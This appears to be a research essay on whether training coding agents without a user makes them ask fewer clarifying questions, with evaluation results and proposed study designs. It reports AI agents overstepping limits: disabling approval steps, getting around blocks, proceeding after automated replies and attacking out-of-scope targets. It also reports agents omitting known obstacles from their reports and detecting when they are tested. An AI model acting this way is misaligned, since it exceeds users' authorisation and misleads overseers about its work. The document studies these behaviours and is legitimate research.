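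| Model | Any unintended outcome: no policy | Any unintended outcome: with policy | Unauthorised transaction: no policy | Unauthorised transaction: with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for each of the older models, which is more evidence that product instructions can change what an agent does. Astra did better without the policy than Sol with it, so the model itself had changed too. Astra scored 57.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with Sol's 37.3%, so in this case better coding didn't come with more overstepping.

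The separate-training claim predicts this result, but the result is also consistent with the carry-over claim. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training between the two models, and Astra might have overstepped even less with less coding practice. The figures also omit how often the agents stopped for approval and how many tasks they finished, so an agent that paused at every step would score very well in this table.

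Astra also accepted refusals more often. When software denied access or showed a policy warning, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. After Auto-review blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training had ended, so it can't have trained the model on them.

The test closest to ordinary use replayed coding sessions by OpenAI staff. For 54,218 tasks, the researchers kept the conversation up to the final turn and had Sol and Astra each produce that turn, using the real Codex software with simulated tool results. A monitoring model flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user wanted a helper that would run hourly to fix failing code checks.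 Without asking first, Astra switched off the approval step for the helper's actions and gave it more permissions than it needed.

OpenAI's explanation of these failures is more useful to the dispute than the counts. OpenAI says misbehaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to complete the task and from reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes it may do anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited. This closely resembles the tendency to proceed by default that the product experiments suggested. OpenAI doesn't say what in the training produced this tendency or report how many clarifying questions each model asked in the replay, though these would have been easy to count.

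These results may somewhat overstate how well the models behave, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In the replay, Astra's reasoning showed such a suspicion in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The difference in serious flags was about the same when OpenAI excluded those runs, but a model can have suspicions it doesn't write down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of suspicion in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on the reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card uses only three evaluations to compare how often the two models reason about being graded.

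### Asking when only a machine replies

The system card also includes results from UK AISI, which gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment. Previous attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the task on the simulated internet.

Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but only automated messages came back, and it sometimes went ahead anyway (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it recognised the messages as automated. These percentages seem to come from a subset of runs that were more likely to involve overstepping, so they aren't typical rates.

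Some of the evaluation software described earlier similarly replies to questions with an automatic message to continue. A model that had received many such replies in training might learn to treat asking as a formality before doing what it had already planned. The ask rate wouldn't reveal this kind of carry-over, because the agent does ask. AISI's result doesn't show where Astra got the habit, if it is one. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, which could be why it continued.

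Clearer instructions almost eliminated the attacks. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Qu and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the statement of consent from their hand-picked scenarios.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools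 when that might be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it did worse on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper didn't name them.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

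That trade-off could support the carry-over claim. An agent that stops to ask permission and an agent that gives up both leave the task unfinished, so a test that scores only the result treats them the same. Training against giving up could therefore also discourage asking, unless the scoring treats justified questions differently. OpenAI hasn't said how it reduced laziness, so this is only a possible explanation.

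On the other reading, the case shows that scope and capability are separate. OpenAI tested them separately, found that the model had got worse at staying within scope while its capability improved, and withheld it. OpenAI's previous release had improved on both. The regression could have come from a change in the alignment training or from something else. A company can also reward persistence in tasks that include a user, so even a proven trade-off between persistence and scope wouldn't show that the lack of a user caused the regression.

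I think the case weakens the more confident versions of both claims. OpenAI was training its models to stay within scope and still produced one that did so less reliably, so a developer's statement that it trains for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will behave that way. But ordinary users never got this model, because OpenAI decided after training not to release it to them. No one has publicly traced the failure to benchmark format, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause. The reported problem also concerned permission and scope, not questions about what the user wanted.

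OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. According to CoinGape, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as saying that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those of agents' work. OpenAI evidently improved the model's abilities again without a general decline on those evaluations, although GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

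GPT-6.2 still had one problem similar to those in GPT-6.1. Its models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. Such omissions weaken the argument that an agent can safely guess and let the user correct it. If the agent finds no fallback value in the bug report, picks null and reports only that the parser is fixed, the user has no reason to check.

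## Studies that could settle the question

To measure how training without a user affects an agent, researchers need models that differ only in whether their training included a user. Neither released models nor the training experiments described so far allow that comparison. Researchers could run a proper test with small open models and existing software, and several groups have carried out parts of one since mid-2026.

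### Four versions of one model

The most direct study starts with a model that can already use tools and follow instructions, and trains copies of it on the same coding tasks. Some tasks leave out a detail that only the user knows, such as a parser's fallback value. During this training, half of the copies have a simulated user who answers questions, and the other half have no one to ask. Half of each group then goes through later training that teaches the model to ask, while the rest train for the same number of steps on unrelated material. Real users then work with the copies in the same product harness, which has a working question tool, without knowing which copy they have.

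The table gives the share of tasks with a missing detail on which each copy would ask. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Coding practice | Later training for asking | If habits carry over | If separate training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | No | 10% | No firm prediction |
| A user answers | No | 30% | No firm prediction |
| Nobody answers | Yes | 25%, because part of the drop remains | 35% |
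| A user answers | Yes | 35% | 35% |

The separate-training claim is about developers who do train for asking, so the most important comparison is among the copies that had this later training. If they all ask equally often, a developer who trains for asking can ignore the format of its coding tasks. If the copies that practised alone still ask less, the habit has persisted despite the later training. Comparing the copies without later training shows whether practising alone reduced asking in the first place.

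The answer could depend on whether the copies that practise alone have a question tool that never returns a reply or no such tool at all, and on the order of the coding practice and the training for asking. Researchers could train extra copies on complete versions of the tasks to test whether having nothing to ask about has the same effect as having nobody to ask.

### How many tasks, and how many training runs

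Suppose the true ask rates are 35% and 25%, as in the last two rows under the carry-over claim. The usual formula for the number of tasks per arm (each version being compared) is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 325*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A slightly more exact formula gives about 330 tasks per arm. Telling 30% from 25% would take about 1,250 tasks per arm. Both figures assume independent tasks. If 33 people did ten tasks each, the study would need more tasks, because one person's requests resemble each other.

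Each arm would need more than one trained model, even with 330 tasks per arm. The study varies the training run, and two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models because training samples the model's attempts at random. Testing on more tasks measures each model more precisely but doesn't show how much another run would have differed.

Differences between training runs can be large. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents to serve simulated customers and found a spread of 6.1 percentage points in success rates across three runs of the same configuration. Behaviour can also differ between runs. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) examined cases in which a model finished without the evidence it needed to answer a question. The model had stopped by choice in 92% of these cases in one training run and 86% in the other.

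A spread of 6.1 points among three runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3.6, some of which comes from the testing. If ask rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing two identical recipes with one run per arm and 330 tasks would produce a "significant" difference about 30% of the time instead of 5%. Restoring 80% power at the 5% level would then take about five runs per arm, or 20 for the whole study.

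Repeating the training is feasible for small models. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) compared two training methods with three independent runs of each. All the runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and used the same data and simulated user. Repeating only the test takes less compute, but it doesn't replace repeated training because it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Liu and colleagues tested two released models three times each and found standard deviations of up to 4.3 points from test noise alone.

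### Two partial versions of the study

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing training with and without a user. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen3.5 on coding tasks. One version of each model got the tasks as single, complete requests, and the other got them as conversations in which a simulated user clarified requirements, changed them or reported bugs. The simulated user was modelled on public logs of coding sessions. The same automatic tests scored both versions.

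The researchers then tested the models on *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that rebuilds 109 tasks from real coding sessions and has a simulated user who reacts to the agent. The correction score adds one point for each correction the simulated user makes and a fifth of a point for each milder nudge.

| Version | 4 billion parameters: runs solved | 4 billion parameters: correction score | 27 billion parameters: runs solved | 27 billion parameters: correction score |
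|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 6.0% | 3.78 | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| Trained on single requests | 17.0% | 6.73 | 27.1% | 2.40 |
| Trained on conversations | 20.6% | 6.58 | 38.5% | 3.44 |

Training without a user made the larger model worse at working with one, as expected if the carry-over claim is true, but it nearly tripled the smaller model's success. Each version has only one result, so either change could partly reflect differences between training runs. The contrast is still a good reason to run the full study on more than one size of model.

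The conversations also used different tasks, chosen to be hard for the model but solvable by a stronger one. To separate the effect of task selection from that of the conversations, the researchers trained the smaller model on single requests chosen in the same kind of way. This version averaged 15.9 on *SWE-Together*'s three success measures, compared with 16.0 for the version trained on conversations, so training on conversations added almost nothing on these repository tasks. Training on conversations helped much more on programming-contest problems that a user explained over several messages, where the model solved 43.2% instead of 29.2%.

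Li and colleagues don't report how often any version asked a question, and their training did not reward asking. The software generated each conversation in advance, and the model supplied only the final reply, so a reply that asked a question instead of fixing the code would have scored 0. This kind of training teaches a model to use what a user has already said. Still, the trained versions already exist, so a next step requiring little extra work would be to give them underspecified tasks and count their questions.

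Bao and colleagues varied the user in both training and testing. Their "weak" users knew what they wanted, but software replaced some sentences in their replies with the word "inaudible". On shop-service tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with clear users solved 53.9% with a clear user and 41.2% with a weak user who lost 40% of sentences. A copy trained with such weak users solved only 39.2% with them, so training with weak users didn't help the model work with them. But every copy had a user to ask during training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained without one would behave.

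### Cheaper designs

A developer could compare saved versions of one model from before and after its agent training, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did for abstention with Tülu 3. This needs no new training, but the agent stage also changes the tasks, the tools and the length of the work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training without a user.

The test conditions can also differ. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compared two models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The rate of valid new edits after a failed test rose from 32% to 64% in one model and from 28% to 57% in the other. But the raw models ran under a different protocol from the finished ones, so the paper calls the comparison descriptive. Ask rates depend heavily on the harness, so a study of them should compare versions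 from late enough in training to run in the same harness.

Another study could vary the share of training tasks that have a user, say from none to 60%, to test the incentive argument directly. If the argument is right, the ask rate on tasks like the parser bug should jump near the 29% threshold calculated earlier, or at a much smaller share if unanswered questions carry almost no penalty. The main weakness is that the model may learn to tell the two kinds of task apart, in which case the share stops mattering. Each share also needs several training runs, so the study is cheap only for small models.

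Without training any models, researchers could run successive releases from several developers in one harness, on the same tasks, and check whether gains on non-interactive benchmarks go with lower ask rates. Recent results don't suggest a simple decline. On the information-seeking tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. The main weakness of this design is that releases differ in many ways besides benchmark score, including any separate training for asking. Researchers would also have to keep the simulated user's instructions fixed, since ask rates can vary with them. On tasks in the same benchmark that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the plan first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% when the user told them to act.

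Companies could run trials in their products that randomly assign users to versions of a model. This would remove the biggest problem with usage records, that users choose their own agents and tasks. But a trial that changes only the product's instructions would, like the harness experiments, test the effect of the product rather than of training. To learn about training, the company would have to build and deploy versions that differ only in whether a user was present during coding practice. Outsiders can't run such a trial, and a company may not want to give customers a version it expects to guess more.

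The easiest step is for developers to disclose how they train their models. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, write that the most common recipe uses fully specified tasks with an automatic check and "no human in the loop", but they give no figures for any company. Developers could publish the share of training attempts that include a user, the share of tasks with missing information, and what happens when a model asks a question in training and nobody is there to answer. These figures wouldn't show how the training affected the model, and outsiders would have to take them on trust. They would be most useful alongside a panel of releases, because researchers could then check whether models that trained with users more often also ask more often.

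### What to count

The ask rate alone is a poor outcome measure for any of these studies. Bao and colleagues added an instruction that made agents ask five times as often after part of a reply was lost, but success changed by less than two points. In 150 conversations where a needed detail appeared to be lost, asking one question at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap.

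A better test would mix three kinds of task: those where only the user can supply missing information, those where the agent can find it in the project, and those where nothing is missing. A good agent asks often on the first kind and rarely on the other two. The second kind matters because an agent can fail by not looking as well as by not asking. In a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the simulated user didn't know every missing requirement, but the project contained evidence for all of them. The eight strongest models still had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they had the full instructions.

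To evaluate an agent's questions, researchers need to know how many gaps it found and how many of its questions were unnecessary. The Ask-F1 score combines these two counts, but any such score depends on a list of acceptable questions. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) checks only whether the agent asked the necessary questions, because penalising extra ones could punish reasonable questions missing from the list. However, an agent that pesters the user could then score perfectly. Having people judge the unlisted questions would be slower but would solve both problems.

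*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) also measures whether the agent uses the answer. If an agent asks at ten points in a task, picks the right question at six and then makes progress at four of those, it scores 60% for accuracy and 40% for progress. Both scores leave out the points where it should have asked but didn't, so an agent that asks once, picks the right question and then makes progress gets 100% on each. A study that uses these scores also needs to count missed questions.

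Researchers should also estimate the value of asking by randomly switching the question tool off in some runs of the same task, rather than by comparing runs that contain a question with runs that don't. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked more often on harder tasks, so the second comparison would make asking look less useful than it is.

The study should let the copies choose whether to ask, because requiring questions would hide how often they ask on their own. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models with either patient or impatient simulated users. When the test fixed the number of questions and the user was patient, the trained models recovered about 50 points more of the value lost to missing details than the original model did. When the models could decide for themselves, both versions asked too little.

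Studies should count out-of-scope actions separately from questions, since agents in the infrastructure study by Ji and colleagues sometimes asked more without overstepping less. Comparing files and logs from before and after each session would reveal actions that the agent doesn't mention.

User effort is harder to measure. Counting corrections is a natural start, and *SWE-Together* found that better-performing agents generally needed fewer of them. But in Li and colleagues' results, the 27-billion-parameter model with the lowest correction score also solved the fewest tasks, so corrections have to be interpreted alongside success. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores success and the burden of asking together, and found that accurate models didn't always have a good policy for asking. Researchers still have to decide how much weight to give the burden of each question, so they should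 show how the ranking changes with that weight.

With real users, the study could record the minutes they spend answering the agent's questions and checking and repairing its work. It should also test what they understand afterwards, since they can correct only those of the agent's guesses that they notice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested understanding by asking people about the code they had produced with an agent and then having them extend it alone. It concluded that coding agents harm understanding.

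### Whether a simulated user is good enough

Real users are expensive, so most of these studies will rely on simulated ones. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on how much that matters. They compared rankings of five coding models with Agent Arena's ranking, which is based on real users' sessions. A benchmark with no user put seven of the ten pairs of models in the same order as Agent Arena and tied one, *SWE-Together* matched on eight, and their own simulator matched on nine. These results are encouraging for simulated users, but a difference of one pair is tiny, and agreement about which model is better doesn't measure how often each one asks.

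The simulator also made mistakes that could affect ask rates. In 52% of replays, it requested work that the real user had never asked for, and in 33% it raised something earlier than the real user had. An agent has less reason to ask when the user volunteers information early. Sixteen people reviewed simulated versions of themselves and said that 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

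The agent might also recognise a simulated user and behave differently, as some models do when they suspect a test. To check this, researchers could run the same copies with real and simulated users, using the same harness and the same opening requests, written by real people. The agent can't tell the two kinds of user apart until the first reply arrives, so it should be equally likely to ask a first question in both conditions. If the rates of asking differ after that, the replies are the cause, either because they sound artificial or because they contain different information. Researchers could find out which by having people reword the simulated replies without changing the information in them.
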